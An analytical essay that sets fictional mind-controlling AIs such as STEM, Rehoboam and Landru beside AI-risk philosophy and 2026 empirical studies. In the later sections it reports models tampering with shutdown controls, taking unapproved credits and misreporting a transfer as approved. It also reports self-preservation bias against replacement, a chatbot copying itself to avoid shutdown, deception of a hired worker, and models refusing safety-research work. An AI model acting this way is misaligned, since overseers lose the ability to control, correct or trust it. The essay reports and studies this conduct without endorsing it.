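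Grey finally learns that STEM planned everything, including the crash and the attack. It wanted a human body, and it picked Grey because he had no other implants. It had also been giving Keen orders for some time. Grey tries to stop his own hand from killing a detective, and for a moment he nearly succeeds. Then his mind gives way under the strain, as STEM intended, and retreats into a dream. He dreams that he wakes in a hospital bed with his wife alive beside him, while STEM walks off in his body.

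The film therefore begins with steering and ends with enclosure. Grey had to agree to every step except the last, and each time he had a good reason. Iceman gave CelestAI a similar rule about consent, but the rule does little to protect people in either story. CelestAI waits for people's lives to get worse, while STEM has Grey's wife killed so that he will need what it offers.

### Rehoboam and the files

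Wintermute and STEM each steer a handful of people, but Rehoboam, the AI in the third season of HBO's *Westworld* (2020), manages an entire population. The season moves from the android theme park of earlier seasons to the outside world in the mid-twenty-first century. Rehoboam has collected everybody's data and uses it to forecast their lives. These forecasts, which hardly anyone knows about, determine who gets a job, a loan or a promotion.

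Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who works in construction, keeps applying for better jobs and being turned down. Dolores, an android who has escaped from the park, shows him his file. Rehoboam predicts that he will kill himself within about a dozen years, so employers have decided he isn't worth training. Dolores points out that this treatment makes the forecast more likely to come true. Rehoboam can steer Caleb without putting a thought in his head, because it closes off his alternatives and leaves him to draw his own conclusions about what he is good for.

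Caleb adds to his wages through RICO, an app that pays people to commit small crimes. The money makes the arrangement feel like his own choice. Near the end of the season he discovers that he is an "outlier", someone whose behaviour Rehoboam can't predict well. The system locks up many outliers in cold storage and edits others with drugs and conditioning. It edited Caleb, then paid him through the app to hunt down other outliers. When he and his friend Francis learned too much, RICO offered each man money to kill the other. Caleb shot first, but for years he has falsely remembered Francis dying in the war.

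Engerraund Serac, who built Rehoboam with his brother, believes that without the machine people would soon destroy themselves. He had his brother confined as an outlier. Serac appears to be the most powerful man in the world, but he wears an earpiece and says what Rehoboam tells him to, sometimes word for word. The machine hasn't exactly taken over his mind, but he has obeyed a better forecaster for so long that he no longer makes his own decisions.

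Dolores breaks the system by sending everyone their file. People read about the marriages and deaths the machine has planned around, and riots begin. Rehoboam's control depends on people not knowing about it, whereas Case could learn all about Wintermute and still have to do the job. In the finale Caleb gets control of Rehoboam and tells it to erase itself.

*Westworld* dropped this idea in its fourth season (2022). Charlotte Hale, an android who has taken a dead executive's place, infects people with a parasite carried by flies, and a tower broadcasts a sound that makes the infected obey. More than twenty years later, she can stop every pedestrian in a New York street at once, and a writer composes stories that direct the daily lives of the city's people, without knowing that they do.

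This works like WOTAN's command signal. The tower makes the control visible, unlike a loan refusal, and gives the heroes something to attack. When another android seizes the tower and changes the order, the people of the city start killing one another. In the serials of the 1960s, captives mostly recovered once somebody dealt with the source of the signal, but here whoever reaches the source can give them a new order.

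### An app for a chicken restaurant

The AI in *Mrs. Davis* (2023), an eight-part comedy series by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, has the most contented users of any in these stories. Almost everyone in the world wears an earpiece and talks to Mrs. Davis, who is kind and always available. She gives people errands and good deeds, and by doing them they earn a pair of virtual wings that other users can see. Those who don't want to earn the wings can have them at once if they agree to die on a set "expiration date". War and famine have apparently ended.

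Sister Simone, a nun who won't use the app, blames it for her father's death. Because she refuses to wear an earpiece, strangers offer to repeat whatever Mrs. Davis is telling them. They are pleased to help, unlike the café customers Miss Kizlet spoke through, who had no say in it. Mrs. Davis wants Simone to find and destroy the Holy Grail. In return, Simone demands that Mrs. Davis shut herself down.

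All this looks like a cunning plan, and the characters spend most of the series trying to guess the machine's real aim. Late in the series, Simone finds Joy, the programmer who wrote the original code as a customer app for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American chicken-wing chain. The company turned the app down, but Joy released it anyway. The angelic wings began as a reward for the chain's customers. The quest also comes from the chain, whose "holy grail" was complete customer satisfaction.

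Everyone had assumed that behaviour this elaborate must have an equally grand purpose, theological or at least political. Mrs. Davis does plot, in that she arranges a long chain of events and tells people what they want to hear, but she has no ambition of her own. She is trying to keep customers happy, according to a definition that nobody meant to apply to the whole human race. When Simone destroys the Grail, Mrs. Davis keeps her word and shuts down, which WOTAN or Colossus would not have done.

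Finding out about the restaurant doesn't make the users any freer. Someone who accepted an expiration date still dies, whether the system that proposed it was meant to rule the world or to improve a loyalty scheme. But the discovery does change what a rebel could do. Simone has no conspiracy to expose, and her neighbours like the service.

### Who answers for what they do?

When a machine moves someone's body against their will, as STEM does to Grey at the end of *Upgrade*, the person hasn't acted at all, but their earlier choices can still matter. Molly in *Neuromancer* paid for her implants by working as a "meat puppet", a prostitute whose mind a device cuts off while her body goes on working. She chose that job without knowing what else her employer would secretly sell. She found out when she came round beside a murdered woman, and she killed the client. Critical Posthumanism compares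 this to the television series *Dollhouse* (2009–10), whose "dolls" have their memories wiped and replaced to suit rich customers. Grey is in a worse position than Molly because he knows what STEM will do by the time he asks it to torture someone. He is to blame for the torture even though STEM controls his movements.

Deception leaves people in control of their bodies but gives them false beliefs. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can be excused for an act if they didn't know what they were doing. The garbage collector is innocent of attacking the interpreter, because he didn't know he was doing it. But he did think he was secretly breaking into his wife's mind, which would have been wrong if she had existed. The Puppet Master also gave him his motive, so it is hard to say how much of that intention was his own.

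People who are dependent may know quite well what is going on but be unable to refuse without serious harm. Aristotle's example was a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do that for its own sake, but the captain does decide to do it, and most people would forgive him. Case is in roughly that position because of the poison in his arteries. Dependence can also grow out of affection. In Gibson's much later novel *Agency* (2020), Verity Jane tests a new AI called Eunice and almost at once lets it run her life. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love a Superintelligent AI* finds it most notable that people in the book trust Eunice with their lives and care about her like a friend. Verity isn't poisoned and could take back her decisions, at least at the start, so she is responsible for more of them than Case is for his.

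People steered by persuasion have the least excuse for what they do. Mrs. Davis's users hear an offer and like it, and they could take out the earpiece. If one of them does something cruel for a pair of wings, "the app suggested it" is a poor defence. But this assumes that the user and the app are evenly matched, and an app that has studied someone for years and talks to a billion others can predict far better than they can which offer will work. Caleb's responsibility is even less clear. He took RICO's money and shot his friend, but Rehoboam had edited his mind beforehand and then made sure that each man had reason to fear the other.

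Armitage is the hardest of them to judge, because he means everything he does and isn't a prisoner in his own body. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines similar cases, in which neuroscientists manipulate a man into reasoning his way to a murder, and argues that the man isn't responsible even though he acts on his own desires. He extends this to everyone, concluding that nobody is responsible in the sense that deserves blame, since everyone's character has causes outside their control. Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, thought responsibility depends on whether people identify with the desires they act on, however they came by them, which would make Armitage answerable for the poison in Case's arteries. Alfred Mele and others hold that how people came by their values matters, and that values someone else installed by bypassing a person's judgement don't count as that person's own. On Mele's view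 the blame passes to Wintermute, and Corto, who comes back for a few minutes before he dies, has only tried to get home from the war.

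## What do these stories assume a machine is and wants?

Wintermute wants to merge because its maker built that compulsion into it, but most of these stories explain less about why their machines want what they do. WOTAN concludes that mankind can develop the Earth no further, and nobody in the serial asks why a problem-solving computer should care whether anyone develops the Earth. Writers can skip the question because they share a stock of ideas about machines, six of which recur in the genre.

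| Assumption | Stories that rely on it | Stories that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A mind appears when enough machines are linked | "Dial F for Frankenstein" | *The War Machines*, *Mrs. Davis* |
| The network has one will | *The War Machines*, *First Contact* | The Hyperion novels |
| It needs or desires human minds | *The Matrix*, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | *Colossus*, "Dial F for Frankenstein" |
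| It acts from malice or pride | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", *Tron* | *Friendship Is Optimal*, *Mrs. Davis* |
| The captive's own will survives underneath | *The War Machines*, "The Best of Both Worlds" | *Voyager*, *Westworld* |
| Destroying or out-arguing the centre frees everyone at once | *The War Machines*, "The Return of the Archons" | "The Age of Steel", *The Fall of Hyperion* |

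*The War Machines* relies on five of the six assumptions. It doesn't assume that a mind emerges when computers are linked, because WOTAN has its ambitions before anyone connects it to another computer.

### One mind from many machines

Clarke's engineers compare telephone switches with brain cells by number and ignore what each does. Adding telephone exchanges only lets a network connect more calls. Nobody has found a mind in the internet, though it now connects billions of computers.

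Engineers make the AI systems that people now talk to by setting up a large network of simulated neurons and training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers until the output matches examples or earns a high score. Bigger networks with more training can generally do more, so Clarke's engineers were right that quantity can bring new abilities. But a company has to decide to train such a system and pay for it, so it doesn't arise by accident when more machines are connected.

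These stories usually also assume that a machine will want something as soon as it wakes up. AM becomes self-aware and soon kills nearly everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gives a reason to doubt this assumption. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If he is right, waking up wouldn't make a machine want to rule, or want anything else in particular.

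The idea of a network with a single will fits present systems badly. A company can run the same model in many thousands of conversations at once, and the copy in one conversation has no access to the others unless engineers connect them. WOTAN, by contrast, is the same mind on both lines when it makes two telephone calls. Simmons's TechnoCore, whose AIs quarrel with each other, is closer to what might happen with several advanced AIs.

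Bostrom suggests that programs able to copy themselves and swap memories might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. It could make more sense to tell them apart by the goals they serve than by the machines they run on. Copies that shared a goal could act together with nobody in command, but this depends on the goal. Two copies can cooperate if both want peace on Beta III, but they are rivals if each wants to be in charge.

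### What would it want with people?

The machines in *The Matrix* want body heat, the TechnoCore wants brains to compute with, and AM wants someone to hate. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Eden (2016) treats *The Matrix* as pulp fiction, separate from scientific ideas about advanced AI.

A machine would have a use for human minds if its goal involved them or if they helped it reach some other goal. CelestAI is a clear case of the first. WOTAN is a case of the second, because it has no hands and needs a workforce. That need is one of the more sensible things about the serial, though it would end once the War Machines could build each other.

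Real AI systems depend on people too, for electricity, chips, repairs and permission to run. A system with its own aims would have a reason to keep people cooperative, but only while it needed them. Colossus uses missiles to force people to cooperate, and doesn't care what its technicians think of it as long as they obey.

### Danger without malice

Ellison explains that AM hates because its makers gave it a mind and left it with nothing to do but think. Few other writers give a reason for a machine's hatred, and researchers who worry about AI mostly consider hatred irrelevant. According to Eden, nearly all careful accounts of the danger reject the idea of a robot uprising and attribute the risk to indifference. On this view, expecting a machine to become hostile by itself is anthropomorphic, because it projects human traits onto something that need not have them. The physicist Stephen Hawking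 compared the danger to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project flooding an anthill without any ill will towards ants.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still be dangerous. His later paper, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), condenses the argument into single sentences about a chess-playing robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess and it can't play while it is off, it should try to stay on. If more resources would improve its play, it should try to get them. The same reasoning gives it grounds to copy itself, improve its own algorithms and resist anyone who wants to change its goal.

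None of this requires the robot to fear anything. Omohundro thinks the same reasoning applies to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. The reasoning has exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. He describes his "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them.

Bostrom calls such intermediate aims *instrumental goals*, things an agent pursues because they help with something else. He argues in his instrumental convergence thesis that some of them, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, not because they have a drive to do it.

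A machine with a modest goal may still use far more resources than the goal seems to require. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the machine loses nothing by using resources and has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

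Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out its conditions. Bostrom himself says that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap technology or has equally powerful rivals. Other philosophers doubt the convergence itself. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites one who argues that agents with different goals may just as naturally adopt different intermediate strategies. The chess robot has a reason to stay on, but whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it has been built to do and whether it can recognize the reason.

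### Landru, told twice

Landru's computer shows what difference this makes, because most of "The Return of the Archons" fits two accounts of it.

Suppose Landru is a tyrant who enjoys obedience and takes refusal as an insult. In Reactor's recap, the Lawgivers kill a townsman called Tamar for disobedience before they turn to Kirk's party. On this reading, Tamar dies because he defied his ruler. Kirk could then try to flatter Landru, frighten him or offer him a second planet. Landru might well spare Kirk if he knelt, but might still want revenge out of pride even if the *Enterprise* promised to leave and never come back.

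Now suppose the machine is a program carrying out an order to keep the peace, rather than a tyrant. It predicts the result of each possible plan and chooses the one with the most peaceful years. As an invented example, say it looks a thousand years ahead. It predicts 990 peaceful years if it keeps running, and 200 if the visitors switch it off, because people will start fighting again. Resisting the visitors will cause some disorder and remove 5 peaceful years, which still leaves 985, so it resists. The program defends itself as fiercely as a tyrant would, even though its calculation gives no value to its own survival.

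When Kirk arrives, both Landrus want the landing party absorbed or dead, and both would kill Tamar. The program would kill him because disobedience spreads. Someone who saw only the executions couldn't tell which Landru had ordered them.

The program and a tyrant would act differently if circumstances changed. Praise has no effect on the program because its calculation doesn't include worship. It might let the *Enterprise* go if it were sure that nobody would follow, and it would leave a second planet alone unless that planet threatened the peace of the first. It would resist the original Landru if he came back to life and tried to change its definition of peace. The clearest difference is that the program would let Kirk switch it off if it came to expect 995 peaceful years without it, which no tyrant would do.

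The Festival is hard to explain as the result of a program. A tyrant might allow a night of rioting simply to enjoy watching it, but a machine that counts peaceful hours would allow one only if the riot produced more peaceful hours than it took away, or if the machine's makers had defined peace carelessly.

Otherwise the computer fits the idea of a program better than that of a tyrant. Spock describes the society as having "the peace of the factory, the tranquility of the machine," and the computer keeps invoking the good of the Body. It may also have served its maker well at first, when keeping the peace meant ending a war that people wanted to end. Bostrom warns that a machine can change in this way. It can cooperate while that serves its goal, then turn on people when circumstances alter, even though its goal stays the same. Someone who expected a tyrant would look for growing arrogance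 and find none.

### Do the researchers project human drives too?

Some critics think this argument makes the same mistake as the films. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, argues that people fear desire in machines more than they fear intelligence, and that the desire comes from the storytellers.

The essay begins with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person online to solve them and claimed to have a vision impairment. According to the transcripts, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and prompted it when it lost track of the job. GPT-4 did make up the impairment, which the essay explains as a statistically likely thing for Mary Brown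 to say.

An essay in Quanta Magazine treats a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, in much the same way. Hinton told his audience in July 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it really didn't want anyone to shut it down. The transcripts show that researchers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also planted a company email that explained the shutdown and how the chatbot might copy itself. When the essay's author asked Hinton about this, he replied with Omohundro's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

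The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the picture of intelligence as a single-minded maximiser. A person fetching a cup of coffee, she says, doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. She thinks the picture comes from somewhere else, and cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says that it describes a big corporation.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, raises a deeper objection, arguing that a living thing cares about its survival because it has to keep rebuilding itself or fall apart. Nothing a chatbot says affects whether it goes on existing. To get a machine that cared, he would build something like a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them and which overheats when it does. Such a robot would put its own existence before its owner's tasks. Di Paolo says it would be a poor servant and might refuse to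 go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

These objections are strongest against loose claims that machines "want to live", and critics were right to correct Hinton's wording. If people tell a chatbot that nothing else matters and then describe an escape route, the experiment can't show that chatbots develop a fear of death.

The objections are weaker against the argument about instrumental goals. Mitchell's coffee fetcher has many other concerns, including what the neighbours would think, which limit how far the errand goes. A machine might have no such concerns unless somebody gave it some. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long used the same errand to make the opposite point, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Chiang's corporation also supports the argument about instrumental goals. A company has no feelings, but it defends itself and gathers resources, and Omohundro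 includes companies on his own list.

Di Paolo may well be right about what it takes to care. But a chess program moves its king out of danger, and anyone can predict this without supposing that it is afraid. It will also give up its queen if that wins the game, which shows that it protects its pieces for the sake of the result. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, similarly attributes the self-preserving behaviour seen in tests of AI agents to goal-directed activity, combined with tools and some awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

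Researchers on this side also warn against projection. Bostrom repeats an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, about old magazine covers that show bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be even less human than the insect's, because the insect at least evolved. Quanta Magazine and Bostrom agree that a machine need not share human desires, but they disagree about whether that makes it safe. Mitchell's own position is less reassuring than the essay's conclusion, since she says that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

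### What tests in 2026 found

The dispute has led to experiments that record what a model does rather than what it feels. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models ordinary office work on a computer. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The model can request more money through the official procedure or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the model's computer is due to shut down before the work is finished, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls.

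The models took this kind of shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The researchers also changed one condition at a time, which is how one would tell the two Landrus apart. When they blocked the official route, forbidden shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. The models took a permitted shortcut less often when it was useless than when it was useful.

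That pattern looks like a program choosing what works. In most cases the model had tried the official route first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. However, some models misreported what they had done, for example by describing an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. The researchers don't claim to know whether that was deliberate.

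Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model made the decision twice with identical performance figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Thirteen of the 23 opposed the switch in the first role but recommended it in the second in more than 40 per cent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5 per cent. As the system in use, a model would bring up switching costs that nobody had mentioned, but it would dismiss the same costs as the replacement.

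Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation and say the term implies no consciousness. It could also be advocacy, since a barrister who argued for whichever side paid would score 100 per cent on this test without fearing for their own survival. Either way, the results are hard to reconcile with a machine that has one fixed will, because the same model supports opposite outcomes depending on its assigned role.

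Training also affects how a model reasons about power. Alparslan and colleagues tested one small open model, OLMo-3, as its developers trained it on problems whose answers a computer can check. The 76 test questions covered topics such as avoiding shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. Before this training began in earnest, 25 per cent of the answers contained reasoning of the kind Omohundro predicted. The figure rose to 46 per cent early in the training and fell to 12 per cent by the end. The absolute numbers are unreliable, since the two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on only 55 per cent of them at the peak. But the pattern doesn't fit a model that became steadily more power-seeking as it learned to succeed.

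In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four leading models would try to sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It confirmed no attempts, but two of the models often refused to help, citing concerns such as being involved in their own training. Computers in mind-capture fiction rarely object openly to their work, and normally conceal their plans until they have enough captives.

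These results come from models of the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later models may behave differently. The results give some evidence of mild, inconsistent instrumental goals, but none of malice or pride.

### The person underneath

The idea that a captive's own will survives is more about people than machines, but it also affects how the machine's control works. WOTAN suppresses Dodo's loyalties without changing them, so she is herself again as soon as the Doctor removes its control.

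This is a fair description of what coercion does. Nearly all the American prisoners who signed confessions or petitions in Korea still chose to go home, so signing hadn't replaced their earlier beliefs. Persuasion and long habit are different because they can change what a person values. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child although they don't especially like children, expecting that they will come to love this one. Their values do change, and there is no earlier self left underneath to free.

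Few stories accept that nobody may be left in a mind once a machine has taken it over. Seven of Nine in *Star Trek: Voyager* and Serac in *Westworld* come closest. Armitage in *Neuromancer* looks like another example until Corto, his original personality, reappears, perhaps because Gibson also found it hard to leave nobody there.

### Arguing with the machine, or unplugging it

Kirk destroys Landru's computer by persuading it that it is evil. The orthogonality thesis explains why this shouldn't work on the kind of machine Bostrom describes. Such a machine might understand perfectly that Kirk values creativity, and even that creativity is good, and still have no goal that this knowledge affects. It would also have a reason to resist changing its goal, since a Landru that valued creativity would do less to keep the peace.

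Present-day language models are easier to influence with words. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated some of their blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced that number to 4, as did giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck. But a reminder isn't a refutation, and it works only while it remains in the model's context. If Landru had been a chatbot, Kirk might have persuaded it and then had to persuade the next copy as well.

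Copies also make software hard to shut down. Bostrom points out that software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular machine, provided its goal survives somewhere. *The Fall of Hyperion* shows another problem with shutdown, which is that destroying a network harms the people who depend on it.

### Why the machine has a voice

Films and television plays need somebody for the hero to face in a scene, as *First Contact*'s writers found with the Borg. An actor can play a single villain, who can threaten, gloat and lose. When the villain dies, the audience knows the story is over.

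Stories that begin with several machines therefore tend to end with one. Colossus joins Guardian, AM absorbs its two rivals, and Wintermute merges with Neuromancer. In reality, several companies build competing models, and each model runs as many copies. The rates in the test by Migliarini and colleagues ranged from 3.5 to 77.7 per cent, so a question about what "the AI" wants has no single answer. A plot about a dozen systems that behave differently, with none in charge, would be difficult to film and to bring to an end.

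Gradual delegation is also hard to put into a scene, because it has no decisive moment. Forster managed it in prose by summarising years at a time. *Star Trek* came close in "A Taste of Armageddon", broadcast the same month as "The Return of the Archons". Two planets have let computers fight a simulated war for centuries, and the people the computers list as dead walk into disintegration chambers. The computers have no voice and no ambition, but Kirk destroys his hosts' machines anyway. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, notes that he happily uses technology for his own purposes but objects when human priorities come second to those of machines. In this episode, though, the priorities belonged to two governments that found a simulated war easier to live with than a real one.

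Making the machine a villain that speaks can also draw attention away from the people who own it. Harper's (2024) quotes a saying from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), set long after a war against thinking machines. People had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." Tobias Vaughn, John Lumic and Miss Kizlet all fit that description, though each of their stories also includes Cybermen or an alien.

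## Could AI control minds in any of these ways?

Tobias Vaughn's plan in *The Invasion* depends on a command signal, and no researcher has found one that works on people. Some signals do affect people without persuading them. In December 1997, a few seconds of flashing red and blue light in an episode of the *Pokémon* cartoon sent nearly 700 Japanese viewers to hospital, many with seizures. Vaughn's signal is a little like that because it only incapacitates people, but WOTAN's telephone call also has to carry instructions.

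Messages too brief to notice seem less effective than their reputation suggests. In 1957 an American market researcher, James Vicary, claimed that flashing "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen had raised sales, but he later admitted it was a gimmick. In a more careful experiment in 2006, Dutch psychologists flashed the name of an iced tea at volunteers, who then chose it more often, but only if they were already thirsty.

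The EU's AI Act still bans AI that uses "subliminal techniques" if they cause significant harm or are likely to, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' own tests at Google DeepMind used ordinary typed conversation, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in some conversations, also told it to use manipulative tactics. The model changed people's beliefs and decisions, but how often it used such tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so even deliberate manipulation falls far short of mind control.

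Language models are easier to command than people are. An instruction hidden in a web page can make an AI agent abandon its user's task and do something else, a security problem called prompt injection.

### Reading the brain and writing to it

Assimilation would need a device that can change what a person wants. Most recent progress has been in reading the brain, which sends information out of it rather than in. Elon Musk's company Neuralink implants a chip with about a thousand electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. Software turns the signals into commands, so a paralysed person can move a cursor or a robotic arm by trying to move. According to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the implant had 21 users in January 2026, and several could control a cursor about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse. Some typed up to 40 words a minute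 by imagining finger movements.

By November Neuralink had more than 30 users and US permission for a larger trial in people paralysed by motor neurone disease, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). This permission does not cover general sale. The hardware has physical limits. Some of the threads in the first patient's brain pulled out of place, and Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out that every thread displaces tissue. A thousand electrodes can pick up only a tiny sample of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

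Writing to the brain is cruder than reading from it. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reported that Neuralink's proposed implant for blind people was still awaiting approval in January 2026, and that Musk expected low resolution at first. An older treatment, deep brain stimulation, sends electrical pulses into the brain to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. It sometimes changes patients' moods or makes them impulsive, but doctors can't use it to give them a particular belief.

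In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield came closer to the scenes in *Upgrade* when he stimulated the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. When he made a patient's hand move, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. He concluded that no stimulation of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would make a patient believe or decide anything. In 2009 the neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and colleagues found a partial exception. When they stimulated one area, patients felt an urge to move a limb, and a stronger current convinced some that they had moved when they hadn't. An urge to move an arm is still very far from Locutus's loyalty to the Borg. Users of Neuralink's implant direct it themselves, and a doctor sets the pulses for a Parkinson's patient.

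### A fly's brain in a computer

Enclosure without a body would require whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works. Researchers have made the most progress on mapping, and have reconstructed the wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, each with roughly 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation based on such a map. When they activated the simulation's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons a fly uses to start feeding.

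The result is impressive, but the simulation isn't a particular fly living on in a computer. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but reveals much less about how strongly they affect each other or how experience has changed them. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no method can yet record more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch each signal from each cell. This is true even of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists published in 1986. Models of the worm reproduce some specific behaviours.

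A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The report estimates that reconstructing one neuron cost about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 for the original worm map. At that price, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, not including the work of making the model run. Nobody can yet be uploaded like CelestAI's customers in *Friendship Is Optimal*. The simulation in *The Matrix* would need a machine that could write a whole world of sensations into the brain, and no such machine exists.

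### Changing opinions by conversation

The evidence for steering is much stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment. In it, 76,977 adults in Britain exchanged typed messages with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. Each model tried to persuade the person of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

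On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

CelestAI persuades people by learning what each of them wants, but giving the real models information about the person made them less than half a point more persuasive. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims also became less accurate, with one version of GPT-4o right 62 per cent of the time with this instruction and 78 per cent without it. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem more likely to be a by-product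 of making so many claims than the reason the method works. However, no model in the experiment had studied anyone for years, as CelestAI does.

A companion study in *Nature* tested chatbots on voters before real elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris. In Canada and Poland, some voters moved up to ten points, and about one in ten said they would now vote differently.

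In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage came from speed, since it answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

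The same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

People may also agree with a chatbot without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause. Chatbots might therefore do more to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents, though signing a petition takes little effort.

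### Outside the laboratory

All these participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for their time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what people fear. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. The stealthy chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, or 21 points.

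Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. The experience of political campaigns fits this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic firm that sent over three million text messages before the 2026 US midterm elections and had about 35,000 conversations with voters, just over one for every hundred messages. AI-generated advertisements and foreign influence campaigns do not seem to have swayed those elections either, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, although some operations may still be undiscovered. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the laboratory results haven't carried over to the real world. An effect of a point or two would be hard to spot in an election result, so the election evidence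 counts more against overwhelming influence than against modest influence.

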